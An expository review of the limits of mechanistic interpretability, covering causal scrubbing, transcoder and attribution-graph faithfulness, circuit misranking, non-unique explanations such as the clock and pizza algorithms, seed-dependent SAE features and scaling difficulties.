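The method also showed that a well-known explanation was incomplete. In a two-layer model, the simple account of how induction heads continue a repeated sequence kept only 35% of the performance. Redwood Research raised this to 86% by letting the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and including more of the information from the first layer.

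### What causal scrubbing can miss

A 2023 forum post, *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, tested the method on small systems with known workings. One system added four digits in a fixed order, and the researchers tried one hypothesis for each of the 24 possible orders. Every order gives the same total, but the loss stayed at zero only for the correct order and the one that swapped the first two digits, whose sum is the same either way. Causal scrubbing can therefore reject a hypothesis that gives the right answers by the wrong steps.

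It can do so only if the hypothesis specifies the steps. A hypothesis that a part "sorts the list" fits any sorting algorithm, and one that something "adds the two numbers" fits both the adding machine and the complete table. The match is also required only on the test data. According to the post, an interpretation is "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it".

Another weakness of causal scrubbing is that it compares average losses. Suppose each input is two bits, and the right answer is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A network that outputs the first bit is right half the time. A researcher wrongly believes that it outputs the second bit. To test this, causal scrubbing keeps the second bit and randomises the first, so the network outputs a random bit and is still right half the time. The average loss hasn't changed, so the false hypothesis scores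 100%.

Comparing the network's answers one input at a time would have exposed the mistake. Errors can cancel out like this only if the original network makes errors, because scrubbing can't improve a perfect network.

Redwood Research lists further limitations of the test. If two properties always occur together in the data, no swap can show which of them a part detects. If no other input shares the property that a swap has to preserve, the test can't be run. A hypothesis can also look complete because it leaves out parts that worsen the model's performance, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2's name task. On prompts where these parts only do harm, ignoring them offsets something else the hypothesis has missed. One proposed remedy is to let an adversary add whatever details would lower the hypothesis's score the most.

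Buck Shlegeris, who worked on the method, later commented on Redwood Research's post that the method's main contribution was negative. It made existing explanations look bad, and Redwood stopped working on interpretability a few months later. Shlegeris thinks nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of any network beyond toy examples. Another researcher replied that several explanations of tiny networks had passed the test, and that the explanation of modular addition held up quite well.

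### Making the same change in the model and its replacement

Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis on the network itself, whereas an attribution graph describes a replacement model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares the replacement to a model organism, which biologists study in place of the species they want to understand. Their findings apply to that species only if the organism resembles it in the relevant respects.

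The paper adds that the Dallas experiment tested Haiku as well as the substitute, because Haiku itself produced "Sacramento". If the transcoder had misrepresented Haiku's computation, its predictions would probably have failed when tested on Haiku. The check isn't fully independent, though, because the transcoder determined which directions the researchers changed.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested their graphs more systematically, on 20 prompts. They ablated each feature in the graph and measured how the activations of later features changed in the original model. The rank correlation between a feature's influence in the graph and its measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Influence along all paths was also a better predictor of how much an ablation would change the output than the direct edges alone.

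This is good evidence that the graphs pick out the right features, but a rank correlation doesn't show whether the effects are the right size. Some of the agreement also comes from features' direct effects on other features, which are almost certain to match the graph, as in the Dallas experiments, so only the indirect effects really test the graph.

A stricter experiment made the same change in the 18-layer research model and its local replacement model. If $\Delta$ is the resulting change in the original's residual stream and $\hat{\Delta}$ the change in the replacement's, two natural measures of agreement are

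$$\text{cosine similarity} = \frac{\Delta \cdot \hat{\Delta}}{\|\Delta\|\,\|\hat{\Delta}\|} \qquad \text{normalised error} = \frac{\|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}\|^2}{\|\Delta\|^2}$$

One layer after the change, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised error about 0.4. Two changes of equal size that point 37° apart would give these figures, since $2 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$.

The errors grew over later layers. The direction of the change drifted gradually, but its size could become very inaccurate. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this happens because the replacement's rescaling factors are frozen. In the original, a larger residual stream is rescaled more strongly, which limits how far a disturbance can grow.

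Larger transcoders reconstructed activations on ordinary text more accurately, but their responses to internal changes were, if anything, slightly less faithful in direction and much less faithful in size. This is another instance of the lookup-table problem. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities.

Tests in the published case studies mostly confirmed the graphs despite these errors, partly because the tests were easier than checking everything a graph predicts. The researchers usually changed a whole group of features, chose the layer where the change had the largest effect, and checked only whether other groups and the output moved in the expected direction. A graph implies much more precise predictions, down to the effect of any one feature on any other. The replacement predicted these individual effects reasonably well a few layers after the changed feature, but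 much worse many layers after it.

### How a cross-layer feature can hide a chain

Cross-layer transcoders can fail under internal changes even when they match every activation on ordinary text. Suppose that, in the original model, a Copenhagen signal in layer 1 produces a Denmark signal in layer 2. The Denmark signal strengthens Copenhagen in layer 3, which strengthens Denmark in layer 4. A single cross-layer feature in layer 1 can learn to write all four signals directly. The table shows the strength of each signal before and after removing the layer 2 signal.

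| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, unchanged | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Replacement, unchanged | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Original, layer 2 removed | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replacement, layer 2 removed | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

In the replacement, the signals in layers 3 and 4 don't depend on layer 2. Training can't detect this difference from the original because it compares the two models only when both are unchanged. The cross-layer graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" has this defect if the original model contains the chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features that only the per-layer graph showed.

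Ameisen and colleagues accept the risk because shorter graphs are easier to read and because researchers can't trace a long chain past a step for which the transcoder has no feature. A shorter graph may be enough for someone who wants to know which word in the prompt led to "Denmark", but it would mislead someone who wanted to stop the answer by editing a middle layer.

### When the worse circuit gets the better score

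A circuit consists of the network's own parts, so it doesn't have this problem of imitation. But to test a circuit, researchers replace the signals from the rest of the network, so its parts receive inputs they wouldn't normally get. Geng and colleagues asked whether this can give the worse of two equally large circuits the better faithfulness score.

They based their main faithfulness score on the KL divergence, which measures how far a circuit's output probabilities are from the full model's. To decide which of two circuits was better, they used 100 new prompts and counted how often each circuit's answer matched the full model's, except in the greater-than task, where they counted valid years. In this test, the connections outside the circuit always carried values from other prompts. They called a pair misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts.

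They compared circuits found by four search methods on four language-model tasks. The table shows how many pairs were misranked and, in brackets, how many percentage points worse the wrongly preferred circuit was on average.

| Search method | Faithfulness measured with resampling | Faithfulness measured with zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 15.9% (1.8) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| Integrated gradients | 24.4% (1.1) | 37.6% (1.4) |
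| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Learned mask | 13.2% (2.0) | 42.9% (11.8) |

The problem doesn't depend on the search methods. Geng and colleagues also made circuits by taking published ones and swapping some of their parts for parts outside the circuit. On the greater-than task, faithfulness scores misranked 4.4% of pairs with resampling and 53.4% with zeros. In the pairs misranked with zeros, the circuit with the better faithfulness score gave valid years 25.5 percentage points less often.

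### Which yardstick to trust

These figures depend on accepting the second test as the standard, but it is also a faithfulness test. Both it and the first column's score are computed by running the circuit with resampled values. The second test differs mainly in using other prompts and in counting answers rather than comparing probabilities.

Counting how often a circuit gives the model's answer can favour the less faithful circuit. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 51% and "John" 49%. A first circuit gives 49% and 51%, and a second gives 90% and 10%. The first circuit's KL divergence from the model is less than 0.001 and the second's is about 0.49, but only the second gives the same answer as the model. Geng and colleagues would treat this as a flaw in the KL score, yet the first circuit imitates the model much more closely. They recognise that a small change can flip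 a close decision, but argue that what matters is how much behaviour is lost in practice.

With resampling, that loss was usually small. An average shortfall of one or two points is one or two prompts in 100, so many of these pairs were nearly tied. The range of 13.2% to 24.4% therefore shows that the score is unreliable for choosing between similar circuits, not that using it often leads to a bad one.

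The results with zeros are harder to dismiss, because a shortfall of 25.5 points is too large to be a near tie and some of the best evidence comes from InterpBench, whose networks have known circuits. In one of these networks, the score misranked the known circuit and an altered version in 71.7% of comparisons with zeros, but only 1.1% with resampling. In the pairs misranked with zeros, the higher-ranked circuit did 61 points worse on average. The ten known circuits tested agreed with their full models on at least 97% of new answers, which supports using resampled answers as the yardstick. But the published circuit for completing Python documentation agreed with its model only 34% of the time.

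To find out whether the replaced signals caused the misrankings, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts and differed by at least half a point. They left the circuits unchanged but restored the original signals on some of the excluded connections. For 96 pairs, they found a choice of signals to restore that ranked the two circuits correctly on both sets.

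For each pair of circuits, they tried up to 50 choices of which groups of connections to restore, covering between 5% and 80% of the groups. Restoring 80% makes both circuits nearly the full network, so success at that level is less surprising. But restoring about 5% was enough for 60 of the pairs. This is good evidence that a few unnatural inputs can decide which circuit scores higher. Restoring connections doesn't provide a better way to score circuits, though, because the restored signals may contain information that the circuit couldn't have computed.

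Neither test checks whether a change inside the circuit has the same effect as the same change in the full network. Geng and colleagues say that a circuit could match the model's answers without recovering its mechanism.

### Paraphrases and certified bounds

Ladner and Althoff tested whether the same SAE and transcoder features stay active when a request is reworded. In one of their examples, a request about cultivating a pathogen activates features related to pathogens. After a slight rewording, the most active features relate to workplace culture instead, so someone using these features to screen requests could miss this one.

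Ladner and Althoff compared the 20 most active features before and after they replaced one word with a synonym from a dictionary database, replaced every content word before the position they examined, or had a language model rephrase the sentence. They divided the number of features in both lists by the number in at least one, so identical lists score 1. The table shows averages over layers.

| Model and method | One synonym | All content words | Rephrased sentence |
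|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

A score of 0.37 means that about 11 of the 20 features stayed on the list, and 0.79 means that about 18 did. The true worst-case score may be lower, since a search can miss the most damaging paraphrase.

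These scores measure robustness rather than faithfulness, because a faithful reconstruction should change when a new word changes what the model computes. Ladner and Althoff point out that an SAE with the same features active on every input would score a perfect 1 but reveal nothing about the model.

They therefore also compared each SAE or transcoder directly with the layer it imitates. For a transcoder, they looked for a number $\delta$ such that

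$$\max_i \big|\,\text{MLP}(h)_i - \text{TC}(h)_i\,\big| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in H$$

Here $\text{MLP}(h)$ and $\text{TC}(h)$ are the outputs of the layer and its transcoder, and $H$ is a continuous region that contains the activations for all the tested wordings of a sentence. An SAE has to reproduce $h$ itself rather than the layer's output. Verification software proves that the difference between the original and the reconstruction is at most $\delta$ throughout $H$, including at points between those activations. A separate search for bad cases shows how large the difference can actually get.

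For GPT-2's SAE at layer 1, the certified bound was below 1, about as large as the differences that rewording caused in the model's own residual stream. The bounds rose in later layers, so high that Ladner and Althoff doubt the features there still support meaningful interpretations. The differences that the search found also rose, so the bounds rose not only because the verifier is conservative.

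Training the layer-6 SAE to reduce the bound lowered it by about 90%. The retrained SAE averaged 13.9 active features, 81% fewer than before. Even so, the researchers could prove that only two or three of the 20 most active features would stay on the list under rewording.

They attribute this mainly to GPT-2, which changed its next-token prediction on 21% of the paraphrases that replaced a single word. That is a reasonable explanation for some of the instability, but it doesn't show how much comes from the model and how much from the SAE. The features may also be more stable than the proof can establish.

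A small certified bound guarantees similar outputs over a whole region, which no finite set of test prompts can do. But it compares only a layer's inputs and outputs, so a substitute could satisfy it while computing the output differently. Each bound also covers only a single layer, so it doesn't show how errors in that layer affect the next.

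## Uniqueness: when several reconstructions fit the same behaviour

A reconstruction may pass every available test and still not be the only one that does. This leads to an argument against treating success on the tests as proof of an explanation:

1. Several incompatible reconstructions of the same behaviour can pass the accepted tests.
2. The tests give no reason to prefer one of them to the others.
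3. An explanation of why an output occurred must describe what actually happened, so incompatible reconstructions can't all be the explanation.
4. Passing the tests therefore doesn't show that a reconstruction is the explanation.

The conclusion follows from the other claims, so anyone who rejects it has to deny one of them.

### Two readings of the same neurons

A toy network with two neurons computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the two input bits $a$ and $b$ is 1:

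$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(a+b) \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(2a+2b-1) \qquad \text{output} = 3h_1 - 2h_2$$

| Input bits | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One 0, one 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

One researcher says that $h_1$ detects whether at least one bit is 1 (any value above 0) and $h_2$ detects whether both are (any value above 1), so the output is "at least one, but not both". Another gives the same explanation with the neurons' roles swapped. Both explanations fit the activations and the output on every input.

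An intervention can distinguish the two readings. If we run the network on one 0 and one 1, but insert the value of $h_1$ from the input with two 1s, the neurons have the values 2 and 1, and the output is 4. The answer is still 1, because anything above 0.5 counts as a 1. The first researcher predicted this, because $h_1$ still means "at least one", while the second predicted 0, because $h_1$ should now mean "both". The first reading also gives the right answer for every other combination of values the two neurons can take.

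*Causal Abstraction* proposes a general version of this test as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. The test requires a high-level algorithm with named variables and a map from the network's activations to the values of those variables. Changing a variable in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network must produce the same output. Researchers usually measure this by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of activation swaps between inputs after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Unlike causal scrubbing, this test includes swaps that should change the output as well as swaps that should not.

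### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to search exhaustively for circuits.

They first tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they listed every way to assign a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron so that the gates matched the activations. The circuits had about 536 such assignments on average, and 45,543 in total.

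They also worked in the other direction, starting with two different formulas for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that could stand for each formula's intermediate variables with 100% interchange intervention accuracy. They found 159 such mappings between variables and neurons, with at least one for each formula.

These totals exaggerate the conflict somewhat. Méloux and colleagues treat two accounts as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. But if one layer computes "at least one" and the next layer copies it, a researcher can correctly locate that variable in either layer. The gate readings also only had to fit the activations, and the toy network shows that a reading can fit the activations but fail an intervention. The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss because they passed the intervention test and still used different formulas.

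The problem grew with the size of the network. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

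However, networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. A language model is much larger than these networks but also does many more things with the same parts, so we can't infer from these counts how many explanations one of its typical behaviours has.

### When any algorithm fits any network

In these searches, each variable had its own neurons. To find variables stored along directions instead, researchers convert the activations $h$ to new coordinates with an invertible function $\phi$, called an alignment map. They then replace some of the coordinates with those from another input and use $\phi^{-1}$ to convert the result back into activations. Distributed alignment search uses a rotation for $\phi$, so it patches along chosen directions.

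The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require $\phi$ to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network that meets five conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all texts is.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
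- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would lead to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The match covers all swaps between values that real inputs produce. It is possible because the activations identify the input exactly, so a flexible enough map can compute the value of any variable for that input, even if the network never does. After a swap, the inverse map only has to produce activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts, and the third condition guarantees that such activations exist. The map, rather than the network, therefore carries out the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

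The theorem guarantees that such a map exists but not that anyone can find it, so they also trained some maps. They used the name task from the indirect-object circuit and a simple algorithm with one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. For Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, a non-linear map reached 100% accuracy even before the models were trained. An untrained model can't do the task, so it doesn't meet the last condition, but the map could still make it behave as if it were following the algorithm.

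Restricting $\phi$ to linear maps makes the test informative again. On the 410-million-parameter model, a linear map came close to a perfect match only after full training, and the match improved roughly as the model got better at the task. In a small network trained to compare pairs of vectors, linear maps fitted two of the tested algorithms much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones. With non-linear maps, this difference between layers disappeared, so it no longer provided evidence about where the network stores the variables.

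But requiring a linear map assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, which is often part of what researchers want to find out. In the Othello network, a linear map to "black" and "white" would do badly because a disc's colour depends on a product of two stored quantities. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

The learned map for the name task did badly on sentences containing names that were absent from the training sentences, which suggests that it had memorised facts about particular names. A third algorithm for comparing vectors stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their non-linear map. The test can therefore still reject some maps and algorithms, but a high score means little until researchers compare it with scores from an untrained network and on unfamiliar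 inputs.

### Clock and pizza

Two networks can also reach the same answers by different methods. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59. They use "clock" for the dial method that Nanda and colleagues found, and "pizza" for a different method used by networks whose attention was fixed to give both numbers equal weight.

The pizza algorithm also places the numbers around a circle, but then takes the midpoint between them. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and the midpoint of 10 and 6 lies towards 8, directly opposite 2. Both pairs add up to 4 (10 + 6 is 16, or 4 on a clock). Every pair that adds up to 4 has its midpoint on the line through 2 and 8, so the network can find the sum from the line the midpoint is on. This requires doubling an angle, which a network can do approximately with absolute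 values, since $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$.

The method has a weakness. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings. The weakness is visible in the formula for the logit of a candidate answer $c$, where $w$ sets the spacing on one circle:

$$\text{clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad\quad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

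Suppose $w = 2\pi/59$. Both 15 + 16 and 1 + 30 equal 31. The clock formula gives the right answer a score of 1 for either pair. The pizza formula gives it nearly 1.00 for 15 and 16 but only 0.03 for 1 and 30, which are almost opposite each other on the circle.

Zhong and colleagues turned this difference into a measure called distance irrelevance. It is near 0 if the logit of the right answer depends only on how far apart the two numbers are, and near 1 if the distance doesn't matter. A second measure, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in each number's embedding. The two responses should be the same in the pizza algorithm, which starts by averaging the embeddings, but generally not in the clock algorithm, which multiplies them.

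| Network | Distance irrelevance | Gradient symmetricity |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attention (pizza) | 0.17 | 99.37% |
| Ordinary attention (clock) | 0.85 | 33.36% |

When the researchers kept only one circle in the fixed-attention network's embeddings, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits. The clock formula still explained about 75%, so someone who tested only that formula might have accepted it.

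In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later disputed how different the two kinds of network are. They trained 703 networks of each type, and in both types the inputs to the first layer of neurons mostly formed the flat disc that the pizza algorithm predicts. They also found this disc in a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and concluded that the clock algorithm doesn't occur naturally.

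The statistics reported by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues don't fully support this. The two types of network still differed strongly in gradient symmetricity, although neither of the older tests always distinguished them. They also report that some neurons in networks with ordinary attention respond partly to the sum $a+b$, as they would if attention had already done some of the multiplication. These networks may combine both methods.

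*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both types of network with one more general algorithm. Each group of neurons with the same frequency narrows the answer down to numbers at roughly regular intervals, such as every fourth number, and several groups together single out one answer. This description is correct for both networks, but it doesn't explain why one of them is less confident about 1 + 30 than about 15 + 16.

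### Features that depend on the random seed

SAEs, like transcoders, learn different features when training starts from different random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in these initial weights. They counted a feature as shared if its input and output directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the corresponding directions of a single feature in the other SAE. Only 42% of features were shared for a layer of Pythia-160M, and 30% for a larger SAE trained on Llama 3 8B.

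Many of the unshared features had good descriptions. One, for example, was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest counterpart in the other SAE responded to word fragments. Even across nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Results were more consistent with older SAE designs and less consistent with larger dictionaries.

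In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that most features were either stable, appearing in nearly every run, or unstable, appearing in almost none. Removing the unstable features did far less damage to GPT-2's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features mostly responded to superficial patterns such as punctuation and parts of words.

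The unstable features also spanned roughly the same region of activation space in each run. A small example shows how this can happen. The directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) span three-dimensional space, and so do

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}\right) \qquad \left(\tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right) \qquad \left(-\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right)$$

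No direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so matching them at a threshold of 0.7 would yield no shared features. In such a case, there may be no answer to which set the network "really" uses, although both sets identify the same region.

SAE features can also look meaningful when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared features from trained Pythia models with features from copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They had a language model describe each feature and then judge from the description where the feature was active. In many settings, especially for larger models, the descriptions for the random copies scored about as well as those for the trained models. As a control, they kept a trained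 model's other weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, and the scores fell to about chance.

The descriptions of the random networks may have been correct, since a random network still gives different activations to different words, and a feature may therefore detect a particular word. But the trained models' features became less tied to single tokens in later layers, while those of the random networks stayed simple. The usual score doesn't capture this difference because it measures whether a description fits a feature.

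### Do the rivals really compete?

One reply to the argument is that many of the competing accounts give the same answer to the question being asked. If the question is whether a model identified Texas before it answered "Austin", it doesn't matter that one SAE has a single Texas feature and another has three. The matching groups among Haiku's features and Llama's neurons are encouraging, but they come from two different models, so they don't show that every good reconstruction of one model would contain the same steps.

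Sun and Toneva define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test whether two networks have equivalent interpretations, they make variants of each that should keep its interpretation, then check whether the variants' activations resemble one another more than they resemble the other network's. A score near 1 means the activations don't distinguish the two networks. Their six known algorithms check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting and two by counting. The sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting ones, so the method detects degrees of similarity. On the name task, GPT-2 and Pythia models resembled others in their own family far more than models in the other family, which agrees with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

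This method can show that two networks probably work alike without anyone explaining either one. It doesn't select one of the 159 mappings for a single XOR network. For the language models, Sun and Toneva made the variants by altering parts outside a published circuit, so if several circuits fit equally well, the variants depend on which one they chose. The method also compares activations through linear maps, so it relies on the assumption that Sutter and colleagues question.

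Another reply is that a single true explanation isn't necessary. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may be good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. They compare the situation to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that describe different quantities but make identical predictions. If two accounts of a network predict the same result for every intervention anyone could make, either is equally useful in practice.

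Accounts that pass the same tests rarely agree to that extent. The two readings of the toy network agreed on every input but disagreed about the result of a swap. The clock and pizza formulas pick the same answer but predict different logits. The non-linear maps predicted swaps perfectly for one set of names and failed on another. In each case, a further experiment could separate the candidates, and researchers can run as many experiments on a network as time and computing power allow. So although the tests already run often fail to single out one account, it is much rarer that no test could.

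Preferring the simpler reconstruction might settle some of the remaining cases. It gives good reason to distrust an eight-layer alignment map, particularly one that fits an untrained model just as well. But Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation, and they doubt that one extra neuron justifies rejecting an explanation. Simplicity can also favour the wrong answer. The clock formula is shorter than the pizza formula but describes the fixed-attention network less accurately.

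## Size and distribution: what large networks do to reconstruction

The networks that researchers have explained almost completely are tiny or do only one thing, whereas the largest language models have trillions of weights and do a great many things. Four separate difficulties make these models hard to take apart, though people often treat them all as a single problem of size. First, the computation has very many parts. Second, a behaviour may depend on hundreds of parts that each matter only slightly. Third, one part may serve many behaviours. Fourth, the output may be thousands of tokens long, with each token depending on the ones before it. A technique that helps with one of these difficulties can be useless for another.

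### Very many parts

Before pruning, an attribution graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token, by inneratom-ai's count. At one minute per neuron, a person would need about 600 eight-hour days to examine the neurons for a single token. Understanding how they interact would take far longer, since they form about 41 billion pairs.

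Until 2023, researchers had found most of their circuits in models about the size of GPT-2 small, and it wasn't clear that the methods would work on much larger ones. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used them to study how Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, chooses the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads, compared with 144 in GPT-2 small, but activation patching still narrowed the search to a small set of heads and MLP layers that write the letter to the output.

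Interpreting those parts was harder than finding them. Some heads attended to the letter of the correct option, and they seemed to find it partly by the option's place in the list, such as "second item". This explained what the heads did well for ordinary questions labelled A to D, but only partly when the researchers replaced the labels with random letters. The study also focused on how the model turns the right option into a letter and left aside how it determines which option is right.

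So the number of parts is mainly a problem of labour, and computers can do much of the searching. The other three difficulties would remain even with unlimited labour.

### Many weak parts

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, that Llama 3 8B and several other models do simple arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general procedure or a memorised table. The heuristics are MLP neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and raise the logits of the answers that fit it. For 226 − 68, one neuron might respond because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and another because the first number is in a certain range. The combined effect of these neurons favours 158, though none of them identifies it alone.

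To test this, the researchers sorted the neurons by the kind of pattern they respond to. Disabling the neurons whose patterns matched a prompt reduced the model's accuracy on that prompt more than disabling other important neurons did. The "lookup table" features that Haiku uses for 36 + 59 are similar, but in that case researchers could reduce the graph to two readable routes.

A more extreme case shows what the usual methods would miss. Suppose a model scores the right answer 5 points above the wrong one, that 1,000 parts each supply 0.005 points (0.1%) of that margin, and that their effects add up.

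Ablating one part lowers the margin from 5 to 4.995. The experimenter can measure this exactly on a single prompt, but many irrelevant parts will have effects of the same size by chance. Averaging over prompts helps, but if the effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.05, the experimenter needs about 400 prompts before the average is two standard errors from zero. An automated search that deletes any part whose removal lowers the margin by less than 0.01 points would delete all 1,000 parts one after another and lose the whole margin. Removing a random 500 parts at once would lower the margin by 2.5, which shows that the group matters but not what each part does.

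A pruned attribution graph has a different problem. Keeping 80% of the influence on the output takes 800 of the parts, which is too many for anyone to read, while a readable graph of 50 parts keeps only 5%. The choice of parts is also arbitrary when they are all equally important. If small differences between two prompts determined which 800 were kept, the two graphs would share only about 640 parts, and a reader might think that the model had used different mechanisms.

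A one-paragraph account that names five parts describes 0.5% of the effect. It could describe much more by treating the parts as a group, if they have something in common. For example, "A thousand neurons each respond to some sign of Texas and raise the logit of 'Austin'" would be short and nearly complete. Similarly, one formula describes most of the modular addition network because its neurons all repeat one pattern. But if each part responds to its own condition, as in the bag of heuristics, a paragraph can only describe the kind of thing the parts do. Predicting the model's answer to a particular sum, including which sums it gets wrong, still requires a list of the individual parts.

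Self-repair makes this worse. Rushing and Nanda thought its practical damage was often limited because the most important parts still stand out, but here no part stands out even without self-repair.

### One part with many jobs

The reverse problem occurs when a single part contributes to many behaviours. Superposition is one possible cause, but a part can also do the same job in many different tasks. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared GPT-2 Medium's circuit for the name task with its circuit for naming the colour of an object in a list. The two circuits shared about 78% of their attention heads.

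The label "name mover" is therefore too narrow for a head that also copies colours. Removing such a head to stop the model from naming people would also damage its answers about colours. But reuse can also reduce the work, because an explanation of a head in one task may carry over to the next. Merullo and colleagues found that some heads that help in the name task did not perform the same function in the colour task. When they altered four heads to make the colour circuit behave like the name circuit, the model's accuracy on colours rose from 49.6% to 93.7%.

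A part's rarer functions are the most likely to go unnoticed. Tigges and colleagues give the example of a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second function, for tornadoes. If a second function accounts for one in 10,000 of a neuron's activations, someone who reads 100 random examples has about a 1% chance of seeing it. Missing it hardly affects an explanation of a typical output, where the neuron is almost certainly serving its usual function, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know everything the neuron could do.

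### Outputs thousands of tokens long

An attribution graph explains one token. Current models often write out long reasoning before they answer, or work as agents that run programs and read the results, so a complete account of one response could require thousands of graphs. The account would also have to connect these graphs, because each token becomes part of the input for later ones. The model draws tokens at random according to its probabilities, so an unlikely word early on can change everything that follows. Gradients can't pass through a random draw, which rules out attribution patching from the final answer back to an early step.

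Errors also accumulate over long outputs. Suppose a replacement model picks the same token as the original 99% of the time, far more often than existing ones do, and its errors are independent. The chance that both models would produce the same 2,000 tokens is $0.99^{2000}$, or about two in a billion. Researchers can prevent this accumulation by giving the replacement the original's text and correcting its errors at every token, but this produces 2,000 separate local models without explaining the output as a whole.

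Some researchers have therefore treated sentences as the parts. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) had a model solve mathematics problems in writing, then had it continue many times from the start of each sentence. They compared the model's final answers when they kept the original sentence with its answers when it wrote something different. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step tended to affect the answer more than sentences that carried out a calculation. This is ablation applied to text, and like other ablations it can understate a part's importance. If the model produces the same idea two sentences later anyway, the original sentence looks unimportant.

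Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes another attempt, by Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin. They compared a reasoning model's predictions with those of the base model it was trained from, token by token, on text the reasoning model had written. The predictions differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the reasoning model writes "Wait" and rechecks its work. When given the "Wait", the base model could continue reasonably well. This suggested that the extra training had mainly taught the model when to use skills it already had.

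In a test of this idea, the base model wrote the output and the reasoning model only signaled when to go back. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. A few decisions can therefore explain much of the difference between two long outputs, though the hybrid doesn't show how the reasoning model makes them.

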